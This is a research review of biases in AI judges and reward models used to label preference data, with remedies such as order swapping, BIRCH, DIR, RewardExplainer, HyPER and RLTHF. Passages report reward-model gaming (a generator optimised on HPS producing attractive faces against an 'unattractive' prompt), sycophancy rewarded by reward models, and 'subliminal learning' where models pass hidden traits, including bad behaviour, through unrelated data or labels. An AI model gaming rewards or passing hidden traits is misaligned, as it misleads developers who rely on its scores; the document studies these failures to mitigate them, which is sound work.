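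Abdel Magid and colleagues compared sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. The reward models HPS and ImageReward scored White subjects highest, even when the text was an insult such as "dishonest". For occupations, the models' preference for men or women tracked the share of women in each job in the United States. The gaps between racial groups' scores varied in size, but the groups' order was consistent. Even a small gap can have a large effect if it is consistent, because optimisation keeps moving the trained model towards higher scores.

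### From raters' taste to generated faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, looked for a bias toward attractive faces at every stage, from the people who label images to the generator. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when asked about image quality, and more strongly when asked about aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking each set, so liking a picture could also have led them to rate the face as more attractive.

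The researchers then edited 100 face pictures, changing one of 40 attributes at a time. Of these attributes, "attractive" correlated most strongly with the scores from four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including HPS v2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64). ImageReward had the lowest correlation, 0.30. Its instructions to annotators stressed fidelity and fit with the prompt more than personal taste, which may explain the difference. Neither CLIP nor the LAION aesthetic scorer showed the pattern.

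This study also retrained generators, which the ReNO audit did not do. Mannering and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three passes through the training prompts, using HPS v2.1 as the reward model. As training went on, a classifier trained on human attractiveness labels gave the generated faces higher scores, and the faces became noticeably younger and more female. A second generator, trained with PickScore, also produced more attractive faces over time.

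They also used ReNO with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Before optimisation, the PixArt-α generator followed the prompt, and its faces averaged 0.15 on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps with HPS v2.1, they averaged 0.87, and the HPS score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. A developer who used HPS to both optimise and evaluate the images would have recorded a clear improvement, even though the generator was now producing the opposite of what the prompt described.

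### When related models label and grade

Evaluation becomes circular whenever the grader shares the bias of the reward model used in training, even if the two are different models. Wu and colleagues trained a generator on VP-Score and found that other reward models also scored its outputs higher. They took this as a sign that VP-Score was reliable, but the other reward models might have shared some of VP-Score's biases.

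Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a form of this problem in text. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model whose training data came from a model related to the judge. It differs from self-preference because the judge is grading another model's answers. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. Each large model then judged the students against one another.

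Write $W_{ij}$ for the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on model $i$'s answers. The leakage score for two models is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}} + \frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right], \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

The score measures the percentage by which each judge's rating of its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. If the students are equally good on average, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gives that student about 38%. The table shows results for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student.

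| How the judge was related to the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
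| The judge only labelled preference pairs, for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to AI annotation. A student that imitates a judge's answers copies its style, while a preference label conveys only a choice between existing answers. A score of 5.2% means that the student wins about 53% of comparisons under its own judge and 47% under the other, a gap small enough that chance could explain some of it. Leakage also depended on which models the researchers paired. Between GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero even when the students imitated the judges' answers.

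Much of the effect came from style and format. In a later test of GPT and Gemini, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their format reduced it to 9.8%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, yet a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether it recognises a model is therefore a poor test for leakage.

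One weakness of the score is that it compares judges only with each other. If GPT-4o and Gemini disagree about a student model, the score counts the disagreement as leakage, even though one of them may be right about the student's quality. For images, it is safer to have people grade the trained generator, or at least to use a judge with no known connection to the one that supplied the labels.

### Traits with no visible trace

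A classifier can find signs of leakage through style. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them. They gave a "teacher" language model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Particle.news, in *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, reported that students mentioned owls more than 60% of the time, against a baseline of about 12%. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, also tested teachers that behaved badly across many situations.

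Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. This suggests that the signal lies in patterns specific to that model rather than in the meaning of the numbers. The cause remains unclear. The traits tested were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research.

Later studies disagree about when the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's parameters and training a small set of added ones. That paper studied open models because OpenAI, whose models show the effect reliably, doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another group transmitted a trait between models with different architectures using ordinary language instead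 of numbers. If so, the requirement for a shared base model may apply mainly to number sequences.

The more relevant case for AI annotation is a judge that writes nothing and only chooses between responses. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges passed traits to neutral students through preference labels alone, each of which holds one bit of information. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same for a judge's scores.

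The choice of which preference pairs to train on can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method for selecting pairs from an existing set. It gives the teacher a prompt describing the trait, measures how much the prompt increases the teacher's preference for the winning answer over the losing one in each pair, and selects pairs using that measure. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, but a student trained on them with DPO shows more of it than one trained on a random selection. This worked even when the student and teacher were different models.

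These experiments used language models and often gave the teacher its trait deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary AI labelling has this effect. An image generator rarely shares a base model with its judge, so the original number-sequence effect is unlikely there. The risk is more plausible for a multimodal assistant trained on labels from a closely related model. An audit that sorts disagreements by visible features could miss such a trait, so a developer would also have to test the trained assistant for behaviour that the labels didn't appear to reward.

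## Reducing bias without new human labels

A developer can reduce some biases without collecting more human labels by prompting the judge differently, retraining it, or correcting the reward model that learns from it. The remedies that use the least compute need only a longer prompt or a second request for each pair, while those that use the most need several models for every label or another round of training.

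### Asking in both orders

To deal with position bias, the developer shows the judge each pair in both orders and keeps the label only if the same candidate wins both times. The share of pairs that fail this test depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped 1,120 pairs of text answers and found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to pick a winner in each pair, and swapping the order flipped between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

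Some reversals could be random. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested this for edited images by also repeating each request unchanged. Qwen3.5 reversed its verdict on 60.9% of pairs after their order was swapped and on 10.5% after an unchanged repeat, so the order caused most of the reversals.

If the judge may also call a pair equal, two requests about the same pair can have four outcomes: the same winner twice, "equal" twice, a winner once and "equal" once, or opposite winners. Only the same winner twice gives a firm preference label. A more lenient rule also accepts a winner when the other result is "equal", which keeps more pairs.

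Discarding the rest changes the sample as well as the labels. Suppose each pair has one vivid and one muted image, and the human reward for the vivid image minus that for the muted one is spread evenly from −2 to 2. The judge adds 0.85 to the vivid image's reward and 0.5 to the left image's, then picks the image with the higher total.

| | One random order | Both orders, consistent verdicts only |
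|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | 100% | 75% |
| Labels that contradict most people | 21% | 12% |
| Kept pairs in which most people prefer the vivid image | 50% | 67% |
| Kept pairs in which the judge picks the vivid image | 71% | 78% |

The labels become more accurate, but the sample now leans towards vivid images, because the rule keeps every pair in which people prefer the vivid image and only half of those in which they prefer the muted one. In the dropped pairs, the colour bonus roughly cancelled a moderate human preference for the muted image, so the label depended on the images' positions. Of the remaining pairs in which people prefer the muted image, 35% still have the wrong label, because the colour bonus is the same in both orders.

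The developer can avoid this by averaging the verdicts instead of discarding the pair. *Hearing the Order* (2025), a paper on audio models, notes that averaging a model's predictions over different orders consistently reduces position bias, though it takes more computing. In reward-model training, a split verdict can count as half a win for each image, which moves their scores closer together.

### Prompts that make the judge inspect each input

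A longer prompt costs less than a second request, though it tends to lengthen the judge's output. Lee and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt in *MM-JudgeBias*. One defined the points on the scoring scale. Another told the judge to verify the question, the image and the answer. The most structured one had the judge break the task into criteria, inspect each input in turn and then combine its findings. Each score below is an average across the benchmark's nine tests, and the best possible score is 1.

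| Judge | Original prompt | Scale explained | Told to check all three | Structured inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.609 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

For GPT-5 mini, the simple instruction produced almost all of the gain. The same instruction made LLaVA-Critic worse, and the structured version barely helped it. LLaVA-Critic is a small model trained specifically for judging, so it may perform poorly on prompts unlike those in its training, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. A developer should test a new prompt on the judge in question before relabelling a batch.

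Changing the judge can matter more than changing the prompt. With the original prompt, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.869 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.858. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a version of the Qwen judge that answers without extended reasoning, scored 0.738, higher than the reasoning version did with the best prompt.

These scores measure whether a judge reacts sensibly to missing, mismatched or slightly altered inputs, not whether it agrees with people. A gain of 0.03 or 0.07 therefore can't be converted into a number of corrected labels.

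### BIRCH: correcting the answers before comparing them

In the park-bench example, the judge correctly identified that the image didn't show the park's name but still chose the answer with a made-up name. Zou and colleagues tested a remedy in which GPT-4o, acting as the judge, first answers the question itself and then uses its answer as a reference. Its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs, so overall accuracy dropped slightly. The judge had started rejecting true details because its reference didn't mention them. In one case, it marked an answer down for correctly stating where a sign was.

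Text-only research found the same weakness. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that checked sentences against an article had a balanced accuracy, which weights correct and incorrect items equally, of 0.769. Adding a reference answer lowered it to about 0.62 because the judge started marking correct sentences as wrong. In a second task, where each question had one acceptable answer, a reference worked better than the source material (0.919 against 0.852), partly because a correct answer there repeated the reference. Most questions about a photograph have many acceptable answers, so a single reference is risky.

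BIRCH, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, builds the reference out of the candidates:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image and corrects it. If an answer mentions a "Boeing 747" and the model of the aircraft isn't clear, the judge changes this to a commercial airliner and notes that it can't confirm the exact model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, which keeps every detail that survived the check.
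3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The anchor covers everything either answer mentioned, so the judge no longer has to treat an unfamiliar detail as an error. The first two steps take one request, and the comparison takes a second. For one open model, the time per pair rose from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

The table shows results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark. The last column is calculated from the published accuracies. People chose the more informative answer in 68% of these pairs.

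| Judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when people prefer the less informative answer | Bias score | Judge picks the more informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% → 75.8% | 26.3% → 45.3% | 59.0 → 44.8 | 82% → 79% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3% → 75.1% | 29.3% → 50.7% | 52.9 → 35.9 | 79% → 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% → 73.4% | 39.3% → 52.0% | 40.6 → 31.4 | 74% → 72% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% → 63.1% | 39.1% → 44.4% | 29.5 → 27.5 | 66% → 67% |

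The largest improvements were a 17-point fall in the bias score and a 9.8-point rise in accuracy, both for Llama. Across eight judges and two benchmarks, accuracy rose by at least 2.6 points in every case. These are large gains for one extra request, but much of the bias towards detailed answers remained. GPT-4o still picked the more informative answer 11 points more often than people did, and it was wrong on more than half of the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer. Its bias score fell because its accuracy rose by 19 points on those pairs and by only 4.8 points on the rest.

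BIRCH can also fail when the correction is wrong. In one example, the right figure was 5,200 million, and one answer gave 5.2 million. The judge didn't catch the mistake and copied it into the anchor. A wrong anchor can do more harm than having none, because the correct answer now contradicts the anchor. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found this pattern in text. Judges that used their own answers as references got better at spotting wrong answers when their own were right, and worse at judging when their own were wrong.

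The quality of the anchors therefore depends on how well the judge interprets images. When GPT-5 scored them for correctness, anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and anchors by the older LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, while the original answers averaged about 3.1 and 3.2. A reliable anchor doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, and in another example the judge had one but still chose a fuller answer that never addressed the question. Developers can at least check anchors easily by reading a sample of them beside the images.

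### Perception-Judge: training on planted visual errors

If a judge misreads images, better prompts will be of limited help. Park and colleagues retrained two small open judges to produce Perception-Judge, published in June 2026. Most of the extra work is in the initial training, since the trained judge needs no more requests per label than before.

The training data began with about 3,000 good answers from an existing preference dataset. A model changed a visual detail in each answer, such as a colour, a count or a position, and left the reasoning intact. It then made a third version with faulty reasoning as well. An automatic check discarded cases in which the change hadn't worked. The approach relies on models being better at introducing a subtle visual error than at finding one.

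During training, the judge ranked the three versions several times and earned a reward for each ranking. Training then made the rankings with above-average rewards more likely. With C for the correct answer, V for the one with only a visual error and W for the one with both errors, the rewards were:

| Ranking, best to worst | Reward |
|---|---|
| C, V, W | 1 |
| C, W, V or V, C, W | 2/3 |
| V, W, C or W, C, V | 1/3 |
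| W, V, C | 0 |

A ranking in the wrong format earned nothing. The method is meant to correct the fault of ranking the visual error above the correct answer, but the scheme oddly penalizes this no more than mixing up the two bad answers.

On planted visual errors, the version built on Flex-Judge-VL-7B was wrong in 14.3% of comparisons, down from 23.5%. Mistakes from misreading the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and mistakes from trusting the answer over the image fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. But the planted errors were of the same kind as those in the training data. On ordinary pairs, excluding ties, agreement with people rose only from 62.3% to 64.5% for this version and from 66.3% to 69.1% for the one built on Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking.

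A further experiment suggests that the planted errors explain little of even that gain. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples in each of three ways:

| Training | Agreement with people on pairs | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 0.404 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% | 0.454 |
| Pairs with planted errors | 64.4% | 0.458 |
| Rankings with planted errors | 64.8% | 0.476 |

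Ordinary pairs produced most of the improvement. The planted errors seem to teach the judge to notice errors of that kind. This is useful if hallucinated details are the main problem in a batch, but it doesn't make the judge much better in general.

Both versions of Perception-Judge also score single answers better than GPT-4o in the published averages, with correlations of 0.466 and 0.457 against 0.439. However, simple averages over the benchmark's 14 tasks are 0.350 and 0.381 for Perception-Judge and still 0.439 for GPT-4o, so the claim that Perception-Judge matches GPT-4o is doubtful.

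### Pooling several judges

Pooling several judges multiplies the cost of every label, but it is well suited to reducing self-preference. Each judge favours a different set of captions, so their biases can partly cancel.

Koyama and colleagues built their ensemble, Pomms, by adding one model at a time and computing a weighted combination of the models' scores. They fitted the weights to 26,382 human judgements of captions and used another 3,298 to choose the models. Pomms therefore avoids the need for new human labels only if a suitable set already exists. The table shows each version's self-preference score and how closely its ranking of captions matched people's on two datasets (rank correlation × 100).

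| Judge or pool | Match with people, Nebula | Match with people, Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 54.1 | 54.6 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| Adding Eagle2-9B | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| Adding LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| Adding DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
| Adding Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |

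The two-judge pool had more self-preference than GPT-4o alone because its second member was the most biased model in the study and the weights rewarded agreement with people rather than neutrality. Adding a third model brought the score well below GPT-4o's, but adding more didn't steadily help. Koyama and colleagues highlight the five-model pool because its self-preference score is closest to zero, but it matched human judgments less well than GPT-4o alone on Flickr8k-Expert. It also gave unusually low scores to captions by one of its own members, LLaVA-OneVision.

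Pooling judges doesn't remove a bias they share. If five judges each add between 0.5 and 1.2 points for vivid colour, their average score will be too high by an amount in that range. In Kohli's panel of nine text judges, all nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, so a majority vote would be wrong on those items too. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong answers on the 51 items were false reports of a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct labels.

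Voting cannot recover an answer that none of the judges gave. In 82 of the 84 cases where the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested was confidently wrong, the median of the three language models matched its answer. On one of their datasets, even picking a correct judge whenever there was one would have performed worse than a human rater.

Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of e-commerce labels, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Their errors were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed each of its members. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

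### Removing a known bias while training the reward model

Deleting suspicious labels after they have been collected can create a new bias or discard many correct labels. In the audit of 400 pairs described earlier, the judge picked the more saturated image 280 times and was wrong in 86 of those cases. If the developer deleted all 280, the less saturated image would win all 120 remaining pairs, and the reward model would learn to penalize saturation strongly. Deleting every pair whose images differ in saturation would avoid that, but it would discard 300 correct labels along with 100 wrong ones.

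Those correct labels also contain information about other qualities. In text, answers with lists may appear mostly with questions that need several steps, so deleting those answers can also remove many questions of that kind. This may partly explain why accuracy fell when researchers deleted formatted pairs from a text dataset, although having less data would also have lowered it.

The developer can instead keep the pairs and train the reward model to ignore the feature, either by reweighting pairs that text alone can explain or by adding pairs in which the feature loses. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third method, DIR, which uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Earlier penalties measured only linear correlation, so they could miss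 a reward model that scored medium-length answers above both short and long ones.

DIR adds a small classifier to the reward model. For each pair, the classifier looks at $\Delta h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers, and guesses a feature label $a$, such as whether the winner is longer. With $q$ for the probability the classifier gives a label and $N$ for the number of pairs in a batch, the reward model minimises

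$$L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log q(a_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log q(a_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The bracket compares how well the classifier predicts a pair's own label with how well the same guess fits labels from the whole batch. If the two are equal, the representation reveals nothing about length. In each round, the classifier improves its guesses, then the reward model changes to make guessing harder. The constant $\lambda$ sets the bracket's weight.

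The experiments covered only text. The correlation between reward and length on a standard test fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The length bias hadn't come directly from the labels, since the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

For sycophancy, the researchers added the phrase "Yes, you are right" to 40% of the training data, placing it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. They then tested the reward models on pairs with the phrase in the worse answer. DIR scored 88.6%, compared with 82.6% for ordinary training.

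DIR reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 51.2% and for lists from 92.5% to 52.0%, where 50% is neutral. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.1% on difficult chat examples but fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on ordinary chat, close to the 92.2% after deletion. The figures for the other methods are identical to those in the earlier formatting study, which used Llama 3 8B. DIR used the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so some of its advantage may come from the starting model.

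Correcting two biases at once can weaken each correction. When DIR targeted length as well as sycophancy, its accuracy on the sycophancy test dropped from 88.6% to 84.4%, erasing more than two-thirds of the gain. DIR lost much less of the gain when the phrase appeared in 80% of the data.

Li and colleagues also trained chat assistants with the corrected reward model. The assistant built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 66.2% on nine standard tests, compared with 62.8% for the baseline, though one quiz benchmark accounts for about three-quarters of that difference. Its answers averaged 679 tokens (word fragments that language models process), compared with 754. A cruder fix, which subtracted a small amount from the reward for each token, lowered the average test score to 61.4%. When the researchers added their own correction to DPO, the assistant's win rate against a common baseline rose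 from 44% to 49%.

For images, the classifier could guess which of two pictures is more saturated or which generator made it.

### Finding biases nobody has listed

DIR needs a label for each feature it removes. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, look for the features automatically. A language model, the explainer, reads a pair of answers that a reward model has scored and suggests what the higher-scoring answer did to earn its score. The researchers then test each suggestion in both directions:

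1. They have another model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and leave the rest alone. The reward should rise.
2. They have it remove the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. The reward should fall.
3. Suggestions that pass both tests become the winners in preference pairs, and those that fail become the losers. DPO on these pairs trains the explainer to make better suggestions.

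For one reward model, the trained explainer's suggestions passed both tests more often than GPT-4o's (48% vs. 36%), but about half still failed at least one.

The explainer helped identify six suspicious preferences in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B from 50 pairs it had scored: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, adding neighbouring topics, assertive phrasing and precise statements of uncertainty. To correct the reward model, He and colleagues added these behaviours to the losing answers in existing human-labelled pairs and trained it on the edited pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. For comparison, He's team trained each reward model on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

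| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

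Ordinary data alone produced 60–70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench for the first two models, but little difference for Skywork, which started out strongest. On a test of general judging ability, the targeted data changed scores by less than 2 points either way.

The tests show that a behaviour raises the reward, but they don't show that the reward is mistaken. He et al. used a language model to help decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality, and some of its choices are debatable, such as precise statements of uncertainty, which a reader might want. A language model may also fail to flag a bias that it has too. For images, the two-way test would require edits that change only one feature. This is easy for saturation but much harder for a generator's subtle style, which a developer is also less likely to identify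 as a bias without help.

### Repaired labels and trained models

Little of this evidence shows what happens to a model trained on repaired labels. Zou, Park, Koyama and their colleagues compared their judges with existing human labels, and He and colleagues tested corrected reward models on benchmarks. Li and colleagues did train new assistants, but for text only, and an AI judge decided which answers won.

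Reducing an annotator's bias on a benchmark may not reduce the trained model's bias in proportion, because optimisation magnifies whatever bias remains. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a bonus of 0.85 for vivid colour made 99% of the generator's output vivid when the penalty $\beta$ was 0.2. A remedy that halved the bonus would still leave 89% of the output vivid.

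## Choosing which examples people should label

A developer who can't remove an AI judge's bias by other means has to pay people for some labels. A typical budget covers only a small share of a large batch, so the developer must choose which pairs people see. The simplest method is to sample at random. The developer can also pick pairs on which the judge is unsure or several judges disagree, or use a router, a model trained to predict where human labels will help most.

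### What uncertainty misses

Suppose an AI judge has labelled 10,000 pairs and reported its confidence in each label, and the developer can afford 1,000 human labels. In 500 of the pairs, one bride wears white and the other wears traditional red, as in the earlier wedding example. The judge picks the white dress with high confidence and is wrong in 400 of these pairs.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Judge's confidence | Wrong labels | Found among the 1,000 least certain pairs | Found among 1,000 random pairs (expected) |
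|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal images | 2,000 | 55% | 900 | 450 | 90 |
| Clearly different images | 7,500 | 95% | 375 | 0 | 38 |
| White dress against red | 500 | 95% | 400 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | | 1,675 | 450 | 168 |

Choosing the least certain pairs finds nearly three times as many wrong labels as the random sample, but none of the errors in the dress pairs. A reward model trained on the corrected batch would still learn to score the red dress lower. The random sample finds only 40 of the dress errors, but it includes only about 50 dress pairs. A developer who sorts the errors by subject would notice that high error rate and could send the other 450 dress pairs to people for labeling.

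Many of the 450 corrections also add little. People tend to disagree about nearly equal images, so a human label for them is often as arbitrary as the AI label it replaces. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, the two annotators called more ties where the AI judges' scores were close. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text, where crowd workers disagreed more on the passages that AI models disagreed on.

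Disagreement between judges also fails to reveal errors that come from a bias the judges share. A developer who asked people to label only the disputed items would never find the unanimous errors that Kohli's panel made.

Uncertainty is still a useful signal. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a text study, found that sending a reward model's uncertain pairs to a stronger judge worked much better than sending random pairs at the same cost. But the stronger judge was another AI model, which may share the reward model's biases.

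Even for training a reward model, the closest pairs aren't the most informative. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose pairs by Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label pins down a model's parameters. Take a reward with one weight $w$, and two candidates that differ by $\Delta$ on the feature it multiplies. One label then carries the information

$$I = \Delta^2\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(w\Delta).$$

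With $w = 1$, a difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025, a difference of 2.4 gives 0.44 and a difference of 6 gives 0.09. The best pair has a difference of about 2.4, and 92% of people would agree on it. If the difference is much smaller, the label reveals little about the feature, and if it is much larger, the developer already knows the answer. Shen and colleagues recommend moderate differences in reward and a varied set of answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that actively choosing which pairs of answers to label produced better reward models than fixed rules did.

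### HyPER learns which labels to buy

A router can learn from results instead of relying on the judge's confidence. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router for text called HyPER:

1. They collected MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs of model answers. Each pair has labels from GPT-4 and from people recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies.
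2. They built training sets that used the human label for some pairs and the AI label for the rest. They trained a reward model on each mix and scored it on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
3. They fitted a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the mix. Its inputs count the pairs with particular properties that went to people, such as those with long prompts or similar answers.
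4. They simulated new mixes, predicted the score of each and kept the best one. This avoids training a reward model for every candidate.

The squared terms in the regression allow the benefit of human labels to level off or reverse. Suppose that sending $x$ hundred complex prompts to people changes the predicted score by $0.6x - 0.05x^2$ points. The gain peaks at 1.8 points with 600 prompts and disappears at 1,200. If nothing else changed, the router would send about 600 to people and the rest to the AI judge.

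The selected mixes produced reward models that scored 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. The improvement was 2–3% when the reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks. In a blog post also called *Hybrid preferences*, Miranda (2024) reports that a mix with about 37% human labels beat the fully human version of MultiPref. The pattern was similar on other preference datasets, including Helpsteer2, ChatArena and AlpacaFarm.

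The result suggests that the AI labels were more useful than the human ones for some pairs. But mixing the two sources could help even if the pairs sent to people were chosen at random, so a stricter test of any router is to compare it with a random mix that has the same number of human labels.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Complexity means how many goals and constraints the user sets, and safety concern means how much discomfort the request causes. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need human labels, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI.

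HyPER doesn't depend on the judge's confidence, so it could catch a confident error like the one about wedding dresses, but only if one of its counts picked out wedding pictures and the benchmark penalised the error. Setup is also expensive, because the researchers needed human labels for all 10,000 pairs before the router could reduce the need for them. The router worked on unseen text datasets, but image pairs would need different features and probably a new dataset labelled by both people and AI.

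### RLTHF looks for labels that don't fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, start with a batch that an AI judge has already labelled and try to find its mistakes. They train a reward model on the batch, then calculate for every pair

$$\Delta = r(\text{labelled winner}) - r(\text{labelled loser}).$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the label fits the general pattern the reward model has learned. A value near zero means the pattern doesn't clearly support the label, and a negative value means the label conflicts with it. The researchers sort the pairs by $\Delta$ and look for two sharp bends in the curve, which roughly separate the trustworthy labels at the top from the doubtful ones at the bottom.

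The researchers reverse the most strongly contradicted labels without human review, and people label the next most doubtful pairs. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that looked most reliable. The cycle then repeats. To reduce human labeling, the researchers run this cycle on a random quarter of the data, and the final reward model relabels the whole set. Each round uses human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the full set.

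They tested the method on two text datasets, HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs of chat answers) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries), with GPT-4o as the first judge. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs (roughly 9,700). On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% (roughly 6,500). Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair on HH-RLHF, and about 5 times as much on TL;DR.

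The researchers also used DPO to train assistants on the resulting labels. The table gives each assistant's win rate against a version trained without preferences, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus 6–7% human, chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, 6–7% human | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

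Part of the gain comes from how the labels are used after selection. In a separate experiment on HH-RLHF that began with GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels, but without repeating them or setting doubtful AI labels aside, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached after five rounds with no human labels. A few thousand corrections in a large batch may therefore change little unless the developer also gives them more weight and removes doubtful AI labels.

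A large caveat is that the "human" labels, which came from the existing datasets, were edited before the experiments. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed those that conflicted with its scores (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and used the edited labels as the correct answers throughout. Some of the edits probably fixed real mistakes, since training on all the original human labels in HH-RLHF had given a win rate of only 51.0%. But RLTHF uses a reward model to find errors, and here another reward model had already made the correct answers more consistent, so 6–7% might not be enough with ordinary human labels.

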